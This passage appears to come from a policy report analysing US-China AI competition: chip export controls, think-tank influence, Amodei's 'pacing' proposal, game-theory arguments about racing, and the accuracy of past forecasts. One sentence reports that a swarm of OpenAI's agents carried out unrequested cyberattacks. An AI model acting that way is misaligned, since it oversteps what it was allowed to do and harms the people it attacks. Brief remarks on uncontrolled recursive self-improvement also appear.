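
Chan offers the best-known evidence that controls speed up China's self-reliance. Chinese companies made nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. But Chinese companies' market share can rise just because Nvidia is not allowed to sell, so a higher share doesn't show how many more chips China makes than it would have made without the controls.

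Controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase amounts to only one extra copy per project every seven weeks. It is also only an association, and a popular model released in the same weeks could have the same effect.

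Beijing's handling of the H200 is more informative. It delayed the chips for months, whereas a government that thought compute was decisive and time was short would probably have taken every chip on offer. The delay suggests that Beijing puts a high value on its own chip industry, which fits Chan's account of its priorities. Beijing also didn't give up on self-reliance when Washington relaxed the rules, which is a problem for critics of controls, who hope that selling chips will keep China dependent on American technology.

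### The House hearing of 16 April 2026

The House Select Committee on China had reached its own conclusions before the witnesses spoke, and it released its investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on the day of the hearing (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). The chairman, John Moolenaar, said in his opening statement that China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot" (Quaggin, 2026).

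The committee heard from Alperovitch, Chan and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump. None of them wanted to abolish the controls, so the hearing covered only part of the debate.

The three disagree about what holds China back. Alperovitch says it "all comes down to compute", not money or talent. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, lists capital, talent and semiconductors. Chan names compute and capital. The difference matters because chip controls do less to slow a laboratory that couldn't afford many more chips anyway. Alperovitch quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said his company's problem was the chip embargo and never funding. Unlike most Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek didn't need outside investors at the time, so the remark is weak evidence about the others.

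Alperovitch called for the strictest controls. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race, and said there should be no licences, "period". He also praised the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress before approving such exports, although this requirement would be unnecessary under the ban he wanted.

Alperovitch also wants to restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly. China's imports of it rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 percent. By these figures, imports from the United States still grew, from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. He sensibly concludes that American controls won't be enough unless countries such as the Netherlands and Japan join them.

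Mahmood focused on theft, recommending a task force against distillation, protection for whistleblowers who report security weaknesses, and security standards for AI laboratories. These measures would support the chip controls if stolen technology is an important substitute for compute, though they do not restrict chips.

Chan argued that controls slow China in the near term but may speed up its chipmaking later, so the government should use them selectively. He wanted it to put most of its effort into strengthening American AI, including through more electricity for data centres, open-weight models and computing power for university researchers. He didn't explain how selective the controls should be, which makes his position hard to compare with Alperovitch's on a particular chip such as the H200.

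### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, presents two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the other, it leaves them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic has a direct interest in the outcome. It sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it needs large numbers of the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy. Its proposals would limit its rivals' access to chips and to Anthropic's models. This interest is a good reason to check its claims carefully, but it is not evidence that they are false.

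In the paper, Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" but also wants them tightened. It argues that they have limited the chips China can make or legally buy, but that smuggling, rented chips and distillation have kept Chinese models close to the frontier. It answers the objection about self-reliance by saying that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. This is true, but it doesn't refute Chan's claim that the controls intensified the effort.

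Anthropic gives no calculation for its estimate of a 12-to-24-month lead, but ChinaTalk's estimates allow a rough check. In those estimates, smuggled and rented chips make up slightly more than half of Chinese compute. At McGuire's growth rate for training compute, 4.2-fold a year, losing that much would set China back about six months. Adding Epoch AI's average gap of seven months gives about 13 months, just inside Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require the equivalent of cutting Chinese compute to about an eighth. Even 13 months is optimistic, because chips already smuggled into China will stay there, though less distillation could lengthen the lead.

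The most detailed reply came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding mainly objects to Anthropic's timeline. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company now expects it by 2028. Ding also argues that general-purpose technologies take decades to change economies and armies, as electricity did. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the long-term costs of controls matter more and their early benefits matter less.

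A forecast that keeps changing is a fair reason for doubt, but that doesn't make a ten-year timeline right. Anthropic also has one good counterexample to the claim that new AI abilities spread slowly. In April 2026, with access to its Mythos Preview model, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Software developers can start using some new abilities within weeks, even if an army takes much longer to reorganize around them. The case for controls is therefore stronger for cyber capabilities than for military power in general.

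Ding also warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants. Anthropic thinks such cooperation is more likely if the United States has a large lead. Neither offers much evidence on this point.

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also responded. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objects that Anthropic is a technology company, not a think tank specializing in international affairs, and explicitly sets aside the merits of the proposals.

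### One strong model, two conclusions

When a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, supporters and opponents of chip export controls both treat it as evidence for their view. Graylin argues that denying China compute can't preserve the American lead, because the gap between the two countries narrowed while Washington was tightening its controls. Anthropic concludes from the same narrow gap that Chinese laboratories are getting around the controls and that the government should stop them.

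Both sides could use a weak Chinese model as evidence just as easily. Supporters could say that the controls were working, and critics could say that China was too far behind to justify the controls' cost.

Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that distillation is a more likely explanation than independent innovation. But in the Epoch AI data he relies on, the longest gap is more than three times the shortest. A fairly steady gap would also appear if Chinese laboratories learned from American papers, or if their compute started lower but grew at the same rate as their rivals'.

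Evidence of which chips trained the strongest Chinese models would help test these views. Graylin's view would gain a lot of support if a laboratory matched the frontier using only Huawei chips, as would Anthropic's if nearly all the best models depended on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek used. Anthropic cites American officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, while other reports say it trained V4 on Huawei's.

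Dependence on smuggled chips still wouldn't show that tighter controls would work, because they might be as unenforceable as Graylin considers the present ones. The price of smuggled chips in China would help test this, since they should become more expensive there than elsewhere if enforcement is reducing the supply.

The November rule could provide a natural experiment. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until about mid-February 2027 if the rule took effect on 19 November as planned. Alibaba and ByteDance, which rely on data centres in Southeast Asia, should be hit harder than laboratories that use chips inside China. If their next models fell behind those of other Chinese laboratories, this would be good evidence that the controls work when the government enforces them. This comparison is better than looking only at the gap with the United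 States, because new measures against distillation would affect all Chinese laboratories. But if BIS granted most of the licences, the experiment would show very little.

### *Red Lines* and the alternative to measuring the gap

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report, argues that policymakers pay too much attention to the gap between American and Chinese AI, becoming complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. It says they should ask instead what Chinese systems can already do, because a model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not an American model is better.

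Remler's correction is useful, and it makes the case for controls less dependent on a race. On his view, controls are worthwhile if they delay when China gets a dangerous capability, even if the gap between the United States and China stays the same. But the gap still matters for defence, because if American companies get a model that can find software weaknesses six months before China gets one, they have six months to repair those weaknesses.

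*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, none of which is a new chip control. For example, Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release and the Department of Energy to test Chinese systems in a classified programme. When he wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late. To judge controls by the capabilities they prevent, a government would need much faster testing.

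The main positions compare as follows:

| Author | What matters most | Position on chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Alperovitch | Compute, and reaching self-improving AI first | No licences for advanced chips; tighter equipment controls |
| Anthropic | A large lead by 2028 | Close the smuggling, rental and equipment loopholes |
| Mahmood | Theft and distillation | No new chip controls among his recommendations |
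| Remler | What Chinese systems can already do | No new chip controls among his recommendations |
| Chan | American strength in energy, research and open models | Keep them, but use them selectively |
| Graylin | Adoption and cooperation on safety | Narrow them to military and mass-casualty threats |

### Did the think tanks influence the rules?

A rule that resembles an institute's proposal isn't proof of influence, since officials may have had the idea first or acted for other reasons. An official document that cites the proposal would be better evidence, as would an author who later helped draft the rule.

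Alperovitch and Anthropic supported the approach in the November rule on rented chips, but the evidence here doesn't show that they caused it. Alperovitch had asked in April for checks on cloud customers so that Chinese companies couldn't train models on chips abroad, and Anthropic made a similar request in May. But BIS said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and didn't credit an institute in its statement. The rule also came days after Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal involving alleged links to Chinese intelligence, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. (Nvidia has since reinstated him.) The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because officials rarely write such a detailed rule in a few days.

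Sometimes the timing makes it less likely that a proposal influenced a bill. Alperovitch told the committee that he had proposed a way to verify the location of chips, as the Chip Security Act would require. His July 2025 proposal names the bill in its title, so the bill came first.

The week after the April hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export control bills, including one against distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). A week is little time to draft a package of bills, so the testimony more likely helped members defend the bills than inspired them.

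The institutes supply facts that people use in the debate. Alperovitch took the DeepSeek founder's remark from a commentary by Lennart Heim at RAND, and Mahmood took the seven-month gap from Epoch AI. Both are now part of the congressional record, but that does not show that either changed a vote.

People also move between institutes, government and companies. Saif Khan researched chip controls at CSET, worked in the Biden White House, and later co-wrote IFP's report on whether to sell Blackwell chips to China. Remler led AI policy in a State Department office before joining CNAS. Ding says that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic. Khan's career is the most suggestive of the three because he wrote about controls before he entered government. He had an opportunity to influence the rules, but his career doesn't show which parts of them, if any, came from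 his research.

The H200 decision shows that think tanks compete with better-connected advocates. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths about AI competition were leading policymakers down "a losing path" (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). BIS published its rule allowing H200 sales the same month. Huang had lobbied intensely for the sales, and the head of BIS later pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia still didn't get everything it wanted, since BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell and Beijing let in far fewer.

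## How do claims about Chinese AGI enter arguments over racing, slowing down and negotiating?

Export controls aim to slow China down, but claims about Chinese AGI also feature in arguments over how fast the United States should go. Some people cite these claims to support a crash programme to build AGI. Others cite them to oppose regulation at home, or to argue that American companies can safely slow down only so far.

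### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" priority rating. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says this would put the government first in line for anything the project needed, from Nvidia's chips to electrical transformers, but would not let it seize private property.

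The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that these are different standards. A programme could meet the first and still be far from meeting the second.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had little evidence that China was pursuing AGI when it recommended a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) argued that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged the two countries "neck and neck" in emerging technologies overall,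 with the leader varying by technology. Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, reported the commission's view that China was catching up in AI. None of these claims is about whether China was pursuing AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages that recommend the programme.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. He did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

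A defender of the recommendation could argue that if AGI brings lasting power, the United States should want it first even if no other country is trying to build it. That would justify building AGI, but not the speed and expense of a wartime project. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a reply that Lovely reprinted, recalls that the original Manhattan Project continued after its leaders should have realised that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Gwern also asks what the United States would do with a year's lead. The first AGI would show other governments that it was possible and give them good reason to hurry.

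Lovely's evidence about China is mixed. He notes that the 2017 plan's revenue target for the AI industry was close to ordinary market forecasts, which suggests normal industrial ambitions. But a seven-year-old revenue target is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories wanted in 2024. Gwern cites the physicist Steve Hsu, a longtime believer in Chinese technology. Hsu met Chinese investors, officials and researchers and came back convinced that nobody there was interested in an AI arms race and that they expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. These are one visitor's impressions from before DeepSeek released R1.

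Ball objects instead that a state-run race might suit China better. He quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and pool its chips there if it chose to. The commission didn't discuss this, how the government would merge competing companies, or whether their many foreign employees could work on the project.

The commission's leaders were still discussing the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February. The commission's 2026 findings on Nvidia chips and the gap in computing power are firmer evidence, but they support export controls more strongly than a crash programme, because a country with a large lead in computing power has less need to hurry.

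### How companies use the race claim

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article draws on research that its author did with three colleagues, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing. They find that American technology companies have used the race claim to seek at least three things.

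Alexandr Wang, as chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, because defence officials were giving the same warnings. In 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

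Some people cite competition with China to argue for lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. More recently, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. People can also cite this competition to discredit critics. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, reports that allies of the technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential risks with two Chinese scholars.

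Transformer describes a group of people and institutes that helped persuade the Biden administration to restrict chip exports, partly out of concern that China might reach AGI first. The group includes CSET and RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, which wants tighter controls. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

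These companies want different and sometimes opposite policies. Anthropic cites the race to argue for restrictions on chip sales, while the investor Marc Andreessen cited it in an essay against safety regulation. Accepting that there is a race is therefore not enough to justify any of these policies.

People who profit from a claim can also be right, and the Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. Wang's statements show why it is better to check claims one by one. JPMorganChase's estimates for 2025 put American companies' AI spending at five times that of Chinese companies, so his figure would be badly wrong as a description of total spending, although he may have meant government spending in an earlier year. But he was right, despite his commercial interest, when he warned of China's surging AI capabilities in an open letter in January 2025, published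 the day after Trump's inauguration and DeepSeek's release of R1.

### How much slowing down does a lead allow?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the race claim in a new way in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for "pacing", which means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, without halting development. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

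An Anthropic co-founder wants companies to accept evaluators first, then democratic countries to coordinate, and finally the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Until there is such an agreement, he argues, democracies can slow down only by as much as the American lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore also wants chip controls and measures against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", even though critics were using it against safety laws of a kind he thought might be needed.

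If Chinese laboratories carry on at full speed, the extra time that American laboratories can gain for safety work before China catches up is no longer than their lead. If the United States is three months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same rate, American laboratories working at half speed would lose half a month of their lead every month, and China would draw level after six months. The American laboratories would have taken six months to make three months' progress, which gives them three extra months for safety work. With a twelve-month lead, they could work at half speed for two years and gain twelve extra months.

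| American lead at the start | Time at half speed before China draws level | Extra time gained | Time at half speed if the US keeps a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 20 months |

The extra time can't be longer than the lead, however the laboratories spread the slowdown out, so Amodei's extra year or two would need a lead of one to two years. Anthropic projects a lead that long for 2028 if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, but Epoch AI puts the average gap at only seven months. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States can't yet slow down as much as he wants without losing its lead, unless China slows down too.

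Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She writes that the implicit answer seems to be "the larger, the better", and Amodei says that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. But this answer doesn't specify when to start slowing down. Qian also points out that one way to widen the lead is recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

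A better answer would calculate the lead the United States needs by adding the time safety work takes to the lead it wants to keep afterwards. If safety work takes six months and the United States wants to stay two months ahead afterwards, a lead of eight months is enough, and anyone who disagrees has to say which number is wrong. Amodei gives a rough figure for the time safety work takes but none for the lead to keep afterwards.

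Qian thinks the real obstacle is psychological, because Americans who fear losing the race will always find another Chinese advantage to worry about. This is probably true of some of them, but it is more reasonable to worry that the US government could overestimate its lead. Recent estimates of the gap range from about three to eight months. A government that believed it was seven months ahead could go at half speed for ten months and expect to keep a two-month lead. If it had been only four months ahead, it would end up a month behind.

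China might not carry on at full speed if the United States slowed its AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. They learn from American models by distillation, and they can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it. The article cites IFP's estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months.

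If this is right, an American slowdown would slow China as well. If Chinese laboratories dropped to three-quarters of their normal speed when American ones dropped to half, a three-month American lead would last a year instead of six months, and a twelve-month lead would last four years.

The 6.5-month figure is the weakest part of the argument. Outsiders can observe only the remaining gap, and a smaller effect of compute combined with less distillation would produce the same gap. ChinaTalk also describes IFP's evidence for its estimate of the effect of distillation as scarce. Chinese laboratories would not slow down immediately, because a laboratory seven months behind still has seven months of American work to learn from, so the lead might shrink considerably before China felt much effect.

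Most safety rules would not slow development nearly this much. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that these rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That argument is plausible for tests and reporting requirements, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate slowdown of the kind Amodei wants.

The Chinese government has shown no wish to join a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay came out, a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook, according to Mint. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told reporters that they were still too far behind for the danger to feel close. These responses support Amodei's assumption that China won't slow down voluntarily, but they don't contradict ChinaTalk's argument that China might slow down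 anyway.

Amodei (2026) still opposes a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Can talk of a race start one?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a more formal version of Gwern's worry that the United States could create the race it fears. It defines a country as racing if the aim of reaching AGI before others drives most of its decisions about advanced AI. The paper begins with the case for racing, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two countries gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the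 other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. They also reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring decisive power. A slightly better AI might not be enough to dominate a rival, who could also steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

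They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. Under their payoffs, a country that races scores the same as one that holds back if its rival holds back (3 points either way), and more if its rival races (1 point instead of 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

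Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does. Let r be the chance that China races if the United States races, and h the chance that China races if the United States holds back. On average, racing is worth 3 − 2r to the United States and holding back is worth 3 − 3h. Holding back is better if

h < 2r/3,

so American restraint has to reduce the chance of a Chinese race by more than a third. If an American race would make a Chinese one certain, holding back is better as long as the chance would otherwise be below 67 percent. With the original payoffs, it would have to be below 33 percent. The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. If a country that held back while its rival raced got −3 instead of 0, restraint would have to reduce the chance by more than two-thirds. (The authors intend only the order of the payoffs to be taken seriously, so these thresholds are just illustrations.)

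An American race to build AGI can cause China to race only if China isn't already doing so. Chinese leaders must also notice the American effort, feel threatened by it and have the means to respond. If they wanted AGI for economic growth anyway, American behaviour would make less difference.

There is reasonable evidence that China was not racing when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper appeared in 2025. They pointed to low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of open-weight models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

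Some evidence also suggests that each country reacts to the other. Mint reported that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. China's 2017 plan worried American defence circles, and R1 led to new calls for deregulation in Washington. Both countries were reacting to plans and products rather than to talk of a race. If Beijing pays more attention to what American models can do than to what Washington says, softer language would do little to prevent a race, and slower American progress might do more.

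The argument about decisive power also affects the dispute over pacing. If a lead of a few months wouldn't let the United States dominate China, it presumably wouldn't let China dominate the United States either. Falling briefly behind would then be harmful but not disastrous, so Amodei's limit would be too strict. The main reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, in which case neither country would have won.

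Experts disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps' argument depends heavily on openness, but a race discourages openness because competitors want to protect their ideas. A fast and secret race would have the dangers Brundage describes, and governments would still have to guess what their rivals can do.

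In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country could still protect enough of its weapons with decoys, concealment and other measures. If he is right, losing the race would be less catastrophic than many people fear. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. So an exaggerated assessment of Chinese progress could be dangerous even if it never caused China to race.

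### Preparing to stop or copy Chinese AGI

In its August 2026 report, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare for China to get close to AGI or build it first. It proposes a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how Washington might block a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. CNAS also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

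An exercise could be useful because it might show that intervention wouldn't work, and it is not itself a plan to attack. CNAS itself warns that it may be impossible to observe AGI's arrival, so a president might not know when to act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, though they don't rule it out if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. Sabotage carries less risk of war, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it only to delay progress, because better chips and methods would eventually let laboratories do the same work in smaller data centres.

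CNAS' recommendation to prepare to copy Chinese AGI fits better with its conclusion that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country that expects to have time to copy its rival's technology has less need to prevent the rival from building it. But China could also copy American AGI, so anyone reassured by this recommendation should also be less worried about a narrow American lead.

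CNAS says policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they can't resolve it. This is sensible, but CNAS's recommendations could still conflict. Its published proposal to practise stopping China's AI programme gives Chinese officials a reason to hide their most advanced work. That would make it harder to track Chinese progress, which CNAS also recommends.

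### The Trump-Xi talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In his July speech calling for human control of AI, Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint took as a reference to American chip controls.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, while the Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* complained that little of substance had come of the meeting. Both reactions are understandable, because a hotline requires very little trust and could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

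The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it.

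An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach. If both countries accepted the same limit on speed, the United States would keep its lead, so Beijing would probably want something in return. The obvious concession is to loosen export controls on chips, but Amodei wants Washington to keep them in place while it negotiates. A ceiling on capability would be more attractive to China, because its laboratories could keep advancing until they reached it. American companies would then lose the lead that most people in Washington are trying to protect.

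Verification is another obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable. The agreement Bessent described covers only military decisions, so it is closer to this idea than to Amodei's pacing. It would still be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

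## How reliable are the assessments, and how can a reader check one?

Governments can't yet verify each other's AI work, so arguments over whether to race or slow down depend heavily on outside assessments. Some of these assessments are now old enough to check against what happened.

### Forecasts and their outcomes

The best-known forecast, that China would surpass the US in AI around 2025, is attributed to Eric Schmidt, but he didn't quite make it. In November 2017 Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, was describing China's new AI plan to a CNAS conference when he said, "By 2025 they will be better than us." Defense One soon turned the remark into a headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

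The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was loosely paraphrasing the Chinese government. The State Council's goal for 2025 was for only some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world. When someone in the audience asked for his own view, Schmidt said he expected the American lead to last another five years, by which time China would "possibly" have caught up. He found it hard to see how China could be ahead by then.

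These distinctions soon disappeared. A caption in the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017) described the United States as "already behind China in AI research". *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary published on the CNAS website a month after the speech, stated that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025.

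The headline forecast was wrong, since the best Chinese models were still seven or eight months behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index in late 2025. Schmidt's own forecast was also too favourable to China, at least for general models, because American companies have led that index since 2023. However, the word "possibly" in his forecast makes it hard to score. China arguably met the State Council's narrower goal, for example in open-weight models.

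In their DigiChina essay *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich warned in February 2018 against "unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States. They found China behind on university AI programmes, qualified teachers, the number of AI companies and the ability to make cutting-edge AI chips. They were right, and their emphasis on chips has held up especially well. The talent gap has changed more, since China now trains many strong AI researchers of its own. Because Triolo and Goodrich named their indicators, a reader can check each one separately.

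Forecasts from 2023 to 2025 erred by both underestimating and overestimating China's progress. Some people expected chip controls to keep Chinese models years behind, but the longest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Others thought DeepSeek's R1 meant that China would soon catch up, but the American lead grew over the rest of 2025.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was more accurate about models than about chips. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), published five months before DeepSeek's R1, concluded that US export controls had achieved "limited success" and had spurred China to build up its own suppliers. Chinese models stayed close to American ones, but Huawei's chip output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, as McGuire forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations.

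These forecasts are too few to give an error rate for think tanks, and they are skewed toward the striking ones that people remember. The forecasts that used chip counts and other named indicators were more accurate than those that extrapolated from one speech or one model.

### How CSET corrected a $70 billion figure

In July 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She published no method and did not say that the money was public or for research. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research.

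Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper, made their own estimate from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018. They took the total for each kind of research and multiplied it by the share that probably went to AI:

| Kind of research | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
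| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

The estimate of AI's share of basic research funding was based on grants by the national science foundation. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants, which made up 3.1 percent of the money. According to the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI received 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read 40 calls for proposals that covered 594 sub-projects. Of these sub-projects, 22 met a strict definition of AI, and 85 met a loose one that included robotics and "smart" systems.

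The military figure is mostly guesswork. The ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that 60 percent of it paid for research, and that the armed forces spent about the same share on AI as civilian agencies did. They thought it highly unlikely that all the unexplained money was military, so even their lower figure is not a true minimum.

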